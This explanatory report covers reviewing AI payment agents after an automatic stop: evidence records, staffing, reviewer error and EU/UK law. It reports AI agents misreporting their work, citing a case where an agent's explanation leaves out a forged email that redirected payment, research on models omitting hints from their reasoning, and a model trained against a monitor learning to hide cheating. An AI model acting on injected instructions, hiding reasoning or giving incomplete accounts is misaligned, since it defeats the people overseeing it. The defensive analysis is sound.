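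Matching the agent's log against the payment provider's records can't reveal an instruction that is missing from the log. In the flour case, the provider's records would confirm the attempted payment of $2,400, but only the mail server's records could confirm the email.

### What AP2's records can prove

AP2 uses hashes to link what the agent bought to what it paid. The shop signs the order, and both the checkout mandate and the payment mandate contain the hash of that signed order. The shop then signs a checkout receipt that contains the hash of the checkout mandate, and the payment processor signs a payment receipt that contains the hash of the payment mandate. In a dispute, a reviewer can check the records in four steps:

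1. Verify the checkout mandate's signatures and check that the order meets the account holder's conditions.
2. Recompute the order's hash from the shop's signed copy.
3. Verify the payment mandate and check that it contains the same hash.
4. Check that each receipt contains the hash of the right mandate.

If everything matches, the reviewer knows that this payment was for this order, and that nobody has altered either since the parties signed them.

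Under AP2, the payment provider should be able to supply the payment mandate and receipt, but only the shopping agent or the shop is expected to supply the checkout mandate and receipt. A reviewer at the provider may have to ask the shop what the agent bought, because a compromised agent is an unreliable source. AP2 has no automatic way to request these records, and it doesn't specify how long companies must keep them or how they should use them to settle a dispute.

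AP2 also doesn't specify how an agent should turn a conversation into a mandate. If the account holder asks for waterproof shoes and the agent leaves out "waterproof", ordinary shoes will pass every check. AP2 requires conventional software to control the screen where the account holder approves the mandate, so the mandate is good evidence of what they approved. But a reviewer can't rely on it to show what they asked for.

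A reviewer can't yet count on finding these records. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* notes that version 0.2 of the protocol is a pre-release. According to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026), a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa will develop the protocol further, along with Verifiable Intent, a Mastercard and Google framework for a shared record of what users approved.

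### What American Express would add

The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework* describes a framework that American Express released on October 13, 2026. Software records the customer's instructions, such as the shop and the maximum budget, and the customer confirms their identity and approves the instructions. The system then creates a unique Intent ID for the instructions and a Proof of Intent Token that represents their main limits. The agent can use the token to get a payment credential restricted to what the customer authorised. The card issuer can later use the ID and token to check the purchase or settle a dispute.

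A reviewer at the card issuer would benefit mainly from having the customer's instructions before the purchase, without having to ask a shop for them afterwards. The instructions can be quite specific. etailment's *American Express* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may buy travel insurance only after it has booked the flights. A reviewer could check that condition against the order of the payments.

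Infobae's *Crean un sistema para frenar compras no autorizadas por humanos* (2026) relays another example from an American Express executive. If a customer asks for white Nike shoes in size 9 and the agent mistakenly sends the order to Adidas, the system would block the purchase. An issuer can see the wrong shop in an ordinary payment request, but it would need the basket's contents to notice the wrong size. American Express plans to provide this information through a separate service called Cart Context, whose specification was unfinished in the spring of 2026, according to American Express' *The next generation of commerce*.

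Vague instructions are harder to check. Under the company's terms, its purchase protection may not cover requests it can't verify, such as "best" or "really nice". The framework also focuses on what the customer approved. In the flour case, it could show that the owner had authorised Easton, but not where the agent found the account ending in 4408.

Nobody uses the framework for live payments yet. Both etailment and ABC Money report that American Express confirmed it had no live integrations. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for card payments, is developing a broader service. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the service would let companies involved in a payment register and retrieve the customer's instructions before, during and after the transaction. This could fill the gap AP2 leaves in retrieving records.

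### How far to trust the agent's explanation

Every entry in the flour log except the last comes from software outside the agent. *Zero-Trust for Agents* (Bouzoukas, 2025) proposes a proxy that intercepts all of an agent's requests and records them in a log that neither the agent nor an administrator can alter. The agent's own explanation deserves less trust. In the flour case, it was accurate but left out the email, the only thing the reviewer needed to know.

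Experiments suggest that such omissions are common. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Claude's incomplete explanations were also longer on average than its complete ones, so a detailed account isn't necessarily reliable.

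Later in 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that models almost always mentioned a hint if it was too complicated to use without working through it in writing. An email with a new account number is easy to follow, so it probably resembles the hints that models didn't mention.

The reasoning can still help a reviewer find problems. In a 2025 experiment at OpenAI, Baker and colleagues used one model to look for cheating by another on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers trained the other model to avoid reasoning that the monitor flagged, that model learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning.

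Current agents use newer models than these, so the percentages may have changed. The OpenAI result is still a reason not to reward agents for explanations that satisfy reviewers. A reviewer can use an explanation as a lead, but should clear an agent only if the outside records support it. An attacker who controls the agent may also have dictated the explanation.

### Saving the evidence when the stop happens

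Some evidence disappears quickly. A web page can change, an agent's working memory can be lost when its program ends, and a compromised agent with mailbox access can delete the email that misled it. The software should therefore block payments first, then remove the agent's ability to delete or send anything, and then copy its conversation, working memory and current permissions. The operator should end the program only after the copying is done. No money leaves during the copying, provided that the block has reached every payment route.

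If each of the invented provider's 10,000 agents reads 1,000 pages a day at 50 kilobytes each, storing every page would take 500 gigabytes a day. The operators could instead keep full copies for a week and save them for longer only when an agent stops. With 40 stops a day and a week of pages for each, the copies saved for longer would take 14 gigabytes a day. For other pages older than a week, the operators could keep just the address and the hash. A reviewer might then be unable to read a malicious page that influenced the agent ten days earlier, but could see that the agent had visited it.

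The provider should also ask the shop to preserve the order and its receipts as soon as the agent's payment permissions are revoked. Wagner and Mushahwar also suggest that companies check whether their procedures for preserving evidence in lawsuits cover agent logs and mandates.

### Limiting what the reviewer sees

An agent's log can contain private letters, medical purchases and travel plans. In the flour case, the reviewer needs one email, the supplier form and a few payment records, but not the rest of the owner's mailbox. Software could show those records first and require the reviewer to give a reason before opening anything else. It could also compare full account numbers and show the reviewer only whether they match.

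Replacing private details with hashes doesn't always hide them. A reviewer who sees only the hash of a card number's last four digits can recover them almost instantly by using a computer to hash all 10,000 possibilities. The usual protection is to add a long random number to each detail before hashing it. AP2 requires shops to sign orders with a method that includes randomness, because a company that received only the hash of an order might otherwise work out what was in the basket by hashing likely combinations of items.

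The same technique makes it possible to delete personal data without breaking the hash chain. The software can hash an email together with its random number, put only the hash in the chain, and store the email and number outside it. If the operator later has to delete the email, it deletes the number too, and every hash in the chain still matches. The reviewer can see that an entry existed, but can no longer read or guess what it contained.

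## Who reviews, in what order and how fast

A complete log doesn't help much if the person reading it profits from one particular conclusion, or can't act on the conclusion they reach. Five parties could do the review:

| Reviewer | What they know | What they gain | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account holder | What they wanted, but rarely how the agent went wrong | Restoring gets their purchases made; refusing protects their money | Renew or withdraw the mandate, but not lift a provider's block |
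| Operator | The agent's instructions, software and conversation | Restoring brings in fees; a finding of fault brings blame | Repair or shut down the agent |
| Payment provider | Payments and recipients across many agents | Restoring brings in fees; refusing avoids refunds | Restore or refuse payments through its own system |
| Scoring service | The score and the figures behind the trigger | Upholding a stop makes its product look accurate | Correct the score |
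| Outside auditor | Whatever the others hand over | A fee from whoever hired them | Only what the others have agreed to accept |

The payment provider is the natural party to decide, because it can carry out the decision and see whether other agents have paid the same account. It still needs the operator to supply the conversation and the account holder to explain what they wanted.

The operator shouldn't decide alone whether to restore its agent. An operator that takes 1% of what its agent spends earns about $36 a day from a typical agent at the invented provider. Unless it also bears some of the fraud losses, it profits from restoring even an agent that is almost certainly faulty. A scoring service has a reason to uphold stops, since each overturned stop is evidence against its product. The payment provider isn't neutral either, since a wrongful stop costs it much less than it costs the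 account holder.

In *TRUST*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) object that AI companies currently define safety standards and settle disputes themselves, without accountability. They propose a system of outside auditing in which software checks, AI models and human experts vote on whether an AI system's reasoning is sound. Auditors put down deposits that they can lose by auditing dishonestly. Huang and colleagues calculate that the result stays reliable even if 30% of the participants are hostile. In tests on reasoning problems, not payment logs, the system was 72.4% accurate. It also splits up the material so that auditors can't reconstruct a company's secret methods, but an auditor could still see a bakery's private email if it were one of the pieces. Such a panel seems better suited to a disputed decision than to a first review that should take less than an hour.

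The account holder's confirmation can be enough when the only question is whether they wanted the payments. If an agent has paid six new suppliers because the firm opened an office, the account holder can confirm this in the provider's app within a minute. The answer has to come through a channel the agent can't use, because an agent with access to the account holder's email could reply in their place.

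The provider also has to ask the right question. In the flour case, the owner would truthfully confirm approving a payment to Easton Flour, so the provider would uncover the fraud only by asking about the account ending in 4408. The account holder's word isn't enough if they may be committing the fraud themselves, or if someone may have copied the agent's key, because the account holder can't see who else is using it.

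### The review, step by step

1. Confirm that the stop took hold. The reviewer looks for payments accepted after the trigger fired, on every route the agent could use. If there are any, money is still leaving and the other steps have to wait.
2. Secure the evidence. The reviewer checks that the software saved the agent's conversation, memory and recent web pages, and asks other companies to keep their records.
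3. Compare the payments with the mandate. The reviewer starts with the payments that set off the trigger and works back to the last one that was clearly right.
4. Find the cause, by tracing the first wrong payment back to the instruction, email or software fault behind it.
5. Look for other agents with the same fault, by searching for the same recipient account, web page or software version.
6. Decide, record the reasons, and send any correction to the scoring service.

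In the flour case, the fifth step could matter more than the decision about the bakery's agent. If other agents have received the forged email, the provider could search for the account ending in 4408 and block their payments too.

Finding the cause is usually the hardest part of a review, and careful reviewers may disagree. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected logs from 220 failed agent runs and had experts identify the component and the step responsible. Agreement between the experts' first answers was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. *DoVer* (2025) also identifies 14 cases in an older collection where the correct answer is uncertain.

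Some of the disagreement comes from the definition of a cause. Chen and colleagues blame the step at which failure became unavoidable, which isn't always the first mistake. If the bakery's operator had installed a check for changed bank details and it had missed this change, they would blame the check, not the agent that acted on the email. This could affect who pays for the loss, but the reviewer doesn't have to settle it before restarting the agent. They only need to understand the failure well enough to judge whether it will happen again.

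### Restore, restrict, replace or end

If the agent had tried to pay Easton's real account, ending in 7731, the reviewer could restore the permission unchanged. Lower limits make sense when the reviewer found no fault but can't explain every payment, or when the operator has repaired a fault but nobody has yet confirmed that the repair works.

If someone may have copied a key or token, the provider has to cancel it and issue a replacement before restoring the agent, because anyone who copied it would otherwise regain access too. The reviewer should end the permission if the operator is fraudulent, if the account holder no longer wants the agent, or if the same fault keeps returning after repairs.

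The actual flour case needs a combination. Nobody stole a key, but the forged email is still in the mailbox, and the agent might act on it again. The operator should remove the email from the mailbox and from the agent's memory, and the owner should sign a new mandate that includes Easton's account number. The provider could then restore the agent's payment permissions with a lower limit for a week.

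Reviewers also make mistakes, which is a reason to prefer reversible decisions. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a security team whose analysts judge 90% of alerts correctly. When they review every alert instead of about an eighth, the probability of acting on a false alarm falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but the probability of catching a real attack also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%, because they dismiss some real attacks.

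With reviewers of the same accuracy, the invented provider would uphold 3.6 of its 4 correct stops on an average day and 3.6 of its 36 wrongful ones, so half of the agents that stayed stopped would be sound. If a second, equally accurate reviewer checked those cases and the two reviewers' mistakes were independent, 90% of the agents that remained stopped would be faulty. Independence is an optimistic assumption when both read the same log, but a second review is still worthwhile before the provider permanently revokes a permission.

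### Correcting the score after a false alarm

After a false alarm, the reviewer also has to get the agent's score corrected, or the trigger can fire again immediately. In the earlier example based on Gao and colleagues' formula, five ratings of 0 lowered an agent's score from 0.95 to 0.56, below the stopping level.

The scoring service should remove the mistaken ratings and recalculate the score. If all five ratings were wrong, the score returns to 0.95. If three were wrong and two were deserved, it becomes 0.95 × 0.9², or about 0.77. The service has to store each rating to do this, because a score of 0.56 alone doesn't show which ratings produced it. For a score like MnemoPay's, the service should instead remove the mistaken violations from the 30-day window.

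The provider may also have to update what the trigger treats as normal. Suppose rule 7 had stopped the bakery's agent from paying the genuine account. Because the provider refused that payment, the account would still be unfamiliar, and rule 7 would stop a second attempt too unless the reviewer first marked the account as known.

Exempting the agent from the trigger for a few days would be simpler, but it would leave the agent unprotected just after a thief may have learned how to imitate it. The scoring service shouldn't award points for being cleared, because operators could then provoke harmless stops to raise their agents' scores. It should still record the false alarm so that the provider can track how often each rule is wrong.

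### How many reviewers

The invented provider has 40 stops a day. Suppose for now that they arrive at random over an eight-hour working day, averaging five an hour, and that a review takes 45 minutes on average. That is 30 hours of work a day, which four reviewers could just finish in their combined 32 hours if cases arrived evenly. Because arrivals are random, reviewers will sometimes have no cases to read, and they can't recover that time when six arrive together.

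The Erlang C formula, which engineers developed for telephone exchanges, estimates the resulting delay. Let *λ* be the number of cases per hour, *h* the average handling time in hours and *c* the number of reviewers. The workload is *a* = *λh*, here 5 × 0.75 = 3.75. The probability that a new case has to wait is:

*P* = *B* / (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*^(*c*−1)/(*c*−1)! + *B*), where *B* = (*a*^*c*/*c*!) × *c*/(*c* − *a*)

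mean wait = *P* / (*c*/*h* − *λ*)

With five reviewers, *B* is 24.7 and the other terms in the denominator add up to 28.8, so *P* is 24.7/53.5, or 46%. The reviewers can finish 6.67 cases an hour and receive five, so the mean wait is 0.46/1.67 hours, or 17 minutes.

| Reviewers | Chance of having to wait | Mean wait in working hours | Mean wait including nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87% | 2.6 hours | 7.8 hours |
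| 5 | 46% | 17 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 6 | 23% | 5 minutes | 14 minutes |

The last column is three times the one before it because reviewers work only eight hours in 24, so cases left over at closing time also wait overnight. With four reviewers, a wrongful stop lasts about eight and a half hours, including the review itself. This trigger starts to lose money at five and a half hours. A fifth reviewer cuts the stop to about 1.6 hours. If each hour of a wrongful stop costs the account holder $100, this saves account holders about $25,000 a day across the 36 wrongful stops. With four reviewers, the backlog takes weeks to reach its average level, so a manager who judged by the first few days might think four were enough.

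Account holders can reduce the reviewers' workload by settling some stops through their own answers in the app. If they settled 12 of the 40 stops, four reviewers could handle the other 28 with a mean wait of 12 minutes in working hours.

#### Nights, weekends and sudden surges

Agents also pay at night and on weekends. If the 40 stops arrive evenly around the clock, two reviewers on duty at all times keep the mean wait to 29 minutes, and three keep it to four minutes. Keeping two on duty takes 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time people before allowing for holidays and sick leave.

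Reviewing only during office hours would be cheaper but much slower. About 107 stops would be waiting on Monday morning. Five reviewers could never catch up, because a week's stops take 210 hours to review and five people work only 200. Six would usually need until Thursday afternoon to clear the weekend's backlog. An agent stopped just after the reviewers left on Friday would wait at least 64 hours, at a cost of $6,400 if the stop was wrong.

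If stops cluster at certain hours, the provider can review many more of them in time by matching shifts to those hours. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulated fraud review for Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. Scheduling the same number of staff hours to match when alerts arrived cut the share that expired unreviewed from 52% to 2%. Many of the simulation's inputs are assumptions, so the direction of this result is more reliable than its size.

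A reviewer should generally start with the case that has the highest hourly cost divided by expected review time. Suppose one revocation costs $300 an hour and takes 90 minutes to review, and another costs $150 an hour and takes 15 minutes. Reviewing the longer case first costs $225 while the other waits, and reviewing the shorter case first costs $75. A purchase that the shop will ship in ten minutes may still have to come before everything else.

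The Erlang formula assumes that stops occur independently, but a faulty software update could stop 200 agents at once. Reviewing each stop separately would take 150 hours, or almost four working days for five reviewers. The search for other agents with the same fault avoids most of this work, because a reviewer who finds the update can treat most of the 200 stops as a single case.

### When nobody reviews in time

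Under Brazil's rules for Pix, according to Zeimarani and colleagues, a bank may hold a suspicious outgoing payment for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. If its staff haven't reached a decision by then, the payment goes through. This spares honest customers a long delay, but when there are too few analysts, many payments go through before anyone has reached a decision. The recipient's bank can block a suspicious incoming payment for up to 72 hours. Since September 2026, people whom a bank has marked as suspected fraudsters have been able to contest the mark and get a decision within seven days. Seven days would be too long for a stopped agent, because at $100 an hour a wrongful stop would cost $16,800.

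A provider could keep the agent stopped until someone reads the log, however long that takes. This is the safest choice if signs of a stolen key triggered the revocation, and it gives a thief no reason to delay the review. But if the provider has too few reviewers, the account holder bears the consequences, and the provider has little incentive to hire more.

It could also restore a small limit after, say, four hours, such as $200 a day, payable only to recipients the agent had paid before the suspicious activity began. If 10% of stopped agents are faulty, the expected loss is at most $20 a day per stopped agent. If the small limit avoids even a quarter of the harm to a sound agent, it saves an average of $22.50 an hour. Without the restriction on recipients, a thief who had taken over 1,000 agents could wait for the deadline and collect $200,000 a day. An attacker might also set off many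 harmless stops to keep the reviewers busy until the deadline passes.

Passing a case to a senior reviewer helps when the first reviewer is stuck. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes fraud review at a large online shop, where analysts could approve an order, reject it or pass it to a senior analyst. Senior analysts were much more likely to reach the right decision, partly because they could contact the customer, but their reviews took far more time. Escalation is therefore a poor remedy for a long queue, because if 30 cases pass their deadline at once, escalating them moves the delay to the senior staff.

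The best default probably depends on why the agent was stopped. An agent whose key may have been stolen should stay stopped and go straight to a senior reviewer. An agent that has only made unusual payments could get the small limit after four hours while it waits for review. Neither should get its full permission back just because time ran out.

### How reviewers make mistakes

Security teams have long received more alerts than they can read. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts cope by suppressing whole categories of alerts, skimming for the most severe ones, and relying too heavily on their software's severity scores. In one large security centre, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. The invented provider's reviewers have a much easier task, since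 one case in ten is a real fault. Even so, a reviewer who has just cleared nine sound agents may expect the tenth to be sound too.

A displayed verdict can reinforce that expectation. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft product that sorts suspicious emails, using 167 security analysts from outside the company. Some analysts saw the product's verdict on each email and others didn't. When the product wrongly called a malicious email harmless, 46% of the analysts who saw the verdict missed the attack, compared with 17% of those who didn't see it. When it wrongly called a harmless email malicious, the error rates were 54% and 48%, a difference that could easily be chance. Bono works for Microsoft, though the first result is unfavorable to its product.

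This suggests that an automatic stop may not itself bias reviewers much, but a label such as "probably a false alarm" could be dangerous. The high error rates on harmless emails may also have arisen because Bono gave analysts four points for spotting a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one. A provider that praises reviewers for catching fraud but not for restoring sound agents might get the same result.

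Other professions show weaker effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a 2026 experiment, wrong AI advice led pathologists to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure made these errors worse but not more frequent. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found people following a machine's advice too readily and four that didn't. The evidence of over-reliance was weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, so results from casual online participants probably exaggerate the problem for trained reviewers.

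Explaining the model's score to reviewers may not improve their decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues had professional analysts review orders that the shop's fraud model could not classify confidently, about 15% of which were fraudulent. They found no evidence that three common methods of explaining the score improved the analysts' decisions. Hiding the score at first may work better. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied on AI less when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. A reviewer could read the payments and record a provisional decision before seeing the score, but would still need to know which payments triggered the revocation.

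#### People reading agents' work

Reviewers can miss errors even without a misleading verdict. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced an error the automatic checks didn't catch. The participants resolved the error in only 28 of the 71 tasks that contained one. In 79% of the tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

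Beginner programmers resolved 17% of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. So when choosing reviewers, a provider should probably prioritize knowledge of payments and fraud over experience with agents.

A recent failure also seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. When a hidden error came right after a task with an obvious failure, participants found it in 12 of 24 cases. When a correct task came in between, they found it in 1 of 11. The samples are small, but if the pattern holds, a run of false alarms could quickly make a reviewer less careful.

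The way software presents a log affects what people notice. In one study from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people judged agents' results with the help of different summaries. They recognised 39% of wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so part of the gap may have another cause. Participants who accepted a wrong result often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

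The third study tested an improved display based on the list of requirements. People found errors faster, but overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% compared with 73%. Their average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. For payments, a sensible display would put each condition of the mandate next to the actual amount, recipient and time, with a link to the original record. A condition should get a green tick only if software has checked it against records from outside the agent.

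#### AI models reading the logs

AI models can already narrow down where a reviewer should look. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, using logs of failed tasks in which several agents worked together. Five recent commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, named the responsible agent in 57% to 82% of cases. They found the exact step at fault in 43% to 52% of short logs (nine steps on average) but only 25% to 39% of long ones (29 steps on average). Judging by the percentages, the test used only 28 long logs, too few to rank the models reliably.

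The logs came from the benchmark introduced by *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), which records what each agent produced but not what it was given. In payment cases, the missing input might be the forged email. Chen and colleagues found that adding the inputs and a description of the system raised accuracy in identifying the exact step where the failure occurred from 17% to 30%. They used older models, so newer ones with complete logs may do considerably better.

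An AI assistant is most useful for work the reviewer can check, such as matching the agent's log to the provider's records, listing payments outside the mandate, and finding where an account number first appeared. It shouldn't clear agents by itself just because its average accuracy is high. At the invented provider, calling every stop a false alarm would be right 90% of the time, so a model that was right in 95% of the cases it cleared would only halve the error rate. The assistant also shouldn't have the power to restore payments, because it reads material that an attacker may have written. An email that tricked the agent under review could also contain instructions for the assistant.

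### Signs that review has become a formality

The overturn rate is the share of stops that reviewers reverse. At the invented provider it should be about 90%. If it drops to 60% without any change in the trigger or the agents, reviewers are probably upholding stops by default. If it rises to 100%, they may be restoring every agent without reading the logs. Even a rate close to 90% doesn't prove that reviewers are reading the logs, since a reviewer could reach it by clearing nine cases in ten at random.

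A short review can be another warning sign. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. A provider can watch for reviews that are much shorter than usual for the same kind of stop, and check whether the reviewer opened the records that mattered. It shouldn't set a minimum time, because reviewers could leave the page open. It would learn very little from asking reviewers how confident they feel.

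Ndichu and colleagues suggest measuring how many alerts nobody investigates and how accuracy changes during a shift. The provider can also compare decisions made when the queue was short with those made when it was long. If agents that did nothing wrong are more likely to stay stopped late in the afternoon, the reviewers are tired or rushed.

The most direct way to test reviewers is to add logs with known faults to their queue, without telling them which ones, and count how many faulty agents they would restore. Telling them the results afterwards may also help them improve. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 28% of hidden errors in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed, though practice could explain part of the gain.

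The provider can also have a second person reread a random sample of decisions. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) notes that these audits use up review time immediately but produce evidence later. If the invented provider added two test cases or rereadings a day to the ordinary queue, the mean wait in working hours would rise from 17 to 22 minutes with five reviewers. With four, it would rise from 2.6 hours to nearly 12, so the provider would need the fifth reviewer before starting these checks.

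## What the account holder is owed

An account holder's rights depend on who stopped the agent's payments. When a bank or wallet company blocks the agent's card or token, payment law in the EU and Britain entitles the account holder to an explanation, and to a working card or token once the reason for the block no longer applies. When an agent platform switches off its own agent, those rules may not apply, even though the agent can't pay in either case.

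### Stops by a payment provider in the EU

*Directive (EU) 2015/2366 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015), known as PSD2, sets the EU rules in force in December 2026. Under Article 68, a provider may block a payment instrument if its contract with the customer allows this and the provider has an objectively justified reason. The reason must concern the security of the instrument, suspected unauthorised or fraudulent use, or, for an instrument with a credit line, a much higher risk that the customer can't repay. "Payment instrument" covers any device or procedure that the customer and the provider have agreed to use for starting payments, so it probably includes a token issued to an agent.

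Article 68 doesn't list a low reputation score as a reason to block a token. If the score fell because the agent suddenly paid six strangers, the provider could reasonably suspect fraud. But Sharif's formula also lowers the score of an agent that has been idle for 30 days, and on some registries a competitor can lower an agent's rating for less than a cent. A provider that blocked a token for one of those reasons alone would struggle to justify it. Honest mistakes are harder to classify, because an agent that orders the wrong shoes with valid credentials hasn't committed fraud. The trigger should therefore record both the score and a reason that fits Article 68.

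The provider must tell the account holder about the block and the reasons for it, beforehand if possible and otherwise immediately afterwards. It may withhold this information if giving it would compromise security or break another law. Advance warning would often give a thief time to spend the money, so the provider will usually send notice of an automatic block after it takes effect.

Article 68 also requires the provider to unblock or replace the instrument once the reasons for the block no longer exist. After a reviewer clears the agent, the provider can therefore hardly keep it blocked just because its 30-day score hasn't recovered.

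Some agents pay directly from a bank account through a payment initiation service, a company that sends payment orders to the customer's bank. The bank can refuse such a company access to an account only if it has evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent access, and it must report the incident to its regulator immediately. It couldn't block a whole agent platform just because its agents had low scores.

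### What the next EU regulation would change

A new Payment Services Regulation is close to replacing these rules. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on October 29, 2026, by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (The Paypers, 2026) gives December 14 as the provisional date for the European Parliament's vote. Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, probably between November 2028 and January 2029.

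A compromise text from the Council of the EU, dated April 2026, contains several changes that matter for a stopped agent:

| | In force now | In the April 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Right to block | Only if the contract provides for it | Available by law, for the same reasons |
| Explanation | Reasons, unless security or another law prevents it | Specific reasons, unless another law forbids it |
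| Review of the block | No fixed deadline | Within two business days |
| Requests to unblock | Possible at all times | Also free human support, at least during business hours |
| Spending limits | Customer and provider may agree on them | Provider can't change agreed limits alone |

A provider has two business days to reassess a block, so it could block an agent at six on Friday evening and wait until Tuesday evening to reassess. If the block costs the account holder $100 an hour, a false alarm would cost $9,600 by then. The text doesn't require a person to do the reassessment, so software could run the same trigger again and reach the same answer. Account holders have a right to human support only if they ask for the agent back, so those who never see the notice might get no human review.

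The rule on spending limits complicates staged responses. A provider could block an agent completely on suspicion of fraud, but lowering its limit from $1,000 to $100 might count as changing an agreed limit without the customer's consent. The account holder could perhaps agree in advance to limits that fall with the score, but nobody has tested whether that would satisfy the rule. Raising a limit again could also take time, because an increase the customer requests remotely takes effect after four hours unless the customer has adjusted that delay or opted out of it.

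### Britain's four-day limit

Britain's rules on blocking payment instruments are similar to those in PSD2. Since October 30, 2024, Britain has also had a fixed deadline for suspicious bank transfers. According to guidance from the FCA, the British financial regulator, a bank may delay an outgoing transfer by up to four business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer.

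FIN's *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024) describes how long a bank can delay a suspicious payment. Suppose a British bakery's agent orders a transfer on a Monday. The bank must normally deliver the money by the end of Tuesday. If it has reasonable grounds for suspicion by then, it can hold the payment until the end of Friday, but only for as long as it needs to decide whether to send it. The bank must also tell the bakery about the delay. Under the government's *Draft SI The Payment Services Amendment Regulations 2024*, the bank is liable for any charges or interest the delay causes.

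The best feature of this rule for anyone designing an agent stop is that the bank must have a reason before the extra time begins, so it can't hold a payment for four days while it looks for one. But the rule covers a single transfer, whereas an automatic stop blocks all of the agent's payments, so a designer who copied the structure would need a much shorter deadline.

### When a platform stops its own agent

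An operator that runs a shopping agent but lets a licensed wallet company handle the money may not need a payment licence. PSD2 also exempts some "commercial agents", people or companies that negotiate or conclude purchases for only the buyer or only the seller. Zammit (2026), in *EU Reaches Compromise On PSD3 And PSR*, writes that the new package narrows the exclusions from payment law, so a platform that falls outside the rules today may later be covered.

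If payment law doesn't apply, the platform's terms largely determine whether it must give notice, explain the revocation or review it by a deadline. Consumer law can invalidate unfair terms, and data protection law still covers the platform's handling of personal data. In the United States, general contract and agency law fills the gaps. Goodwin, a law firm that advises financial technology companies, expects courts to decide disputes between users and platforms case by case, based on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist (*Authorizing Agentic Payments*).

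### Is an agent's score a decision about a person?

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, protects people from decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person reach a human, give their view and contest the decision.

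In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice applied Article 22 to SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. By the same reasoning, a service that scores agents but never handles money could be responsible for a decision if payment providers almost automatically stop agents whose scores fall.

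Treating an agent's score this way makes sense for good reasons. A consumer's agent buys what that consumer wants, so the record behind the score is largely a record of the consumer's spending. A low score can also cause the consumer to miss a rent payment or lose a flight. And an automatic stop is by definition made without a human decision, which a review several hours later doesn't change.

The opposing argument is that SCHUFA's score predicted whether a particular person would repay a debt, while an agent's score may only indicate faulty software. If a bad update lowers the scores of 10,000 agents, the lower scores aren't evidence about the agents' owners. Most owners can still make payments themselves, so a stop lasting an hour may not be significant enough for Article 22. The GDPR protects only individuals, so a large firm with a purchasing agent couldn't rely on it.

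Article 22 seems most likely to apply when the provider refuses every new agent on the same account, because that decision is about the account holder rather than the software. Even if it stops only the one agent, the provider would be wise to offer what Article 22 requires. The safeguard already includes a human review, so the provider would only need to add a way for the account holder to take part.

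### Logs and oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's strict rules on logging and human oversight apply to uses that the Act classes as high-risk. Shopping isn't one of them, but assessing people's creditworthiness is, except when the system is used to detect financial fraud. That exception probably covers a score that a provider uses only to stop suspicious agents, but probably not a lender's use of the same score to judge the agent's owner. An agent's other work could also make it high-risk, for example if it assigned tasks to freelancers based on their past behaviour and then paid them.

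Under EU law, a high-risk AI system must record events automatically, and both its provider and the organisation using it must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand and override its output and to halt it, and they must be aware that people tend to trust software too much. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses such as credit assessment and managing workers. They will apply to AI in regulated products such as machinery from August 2, 2028.

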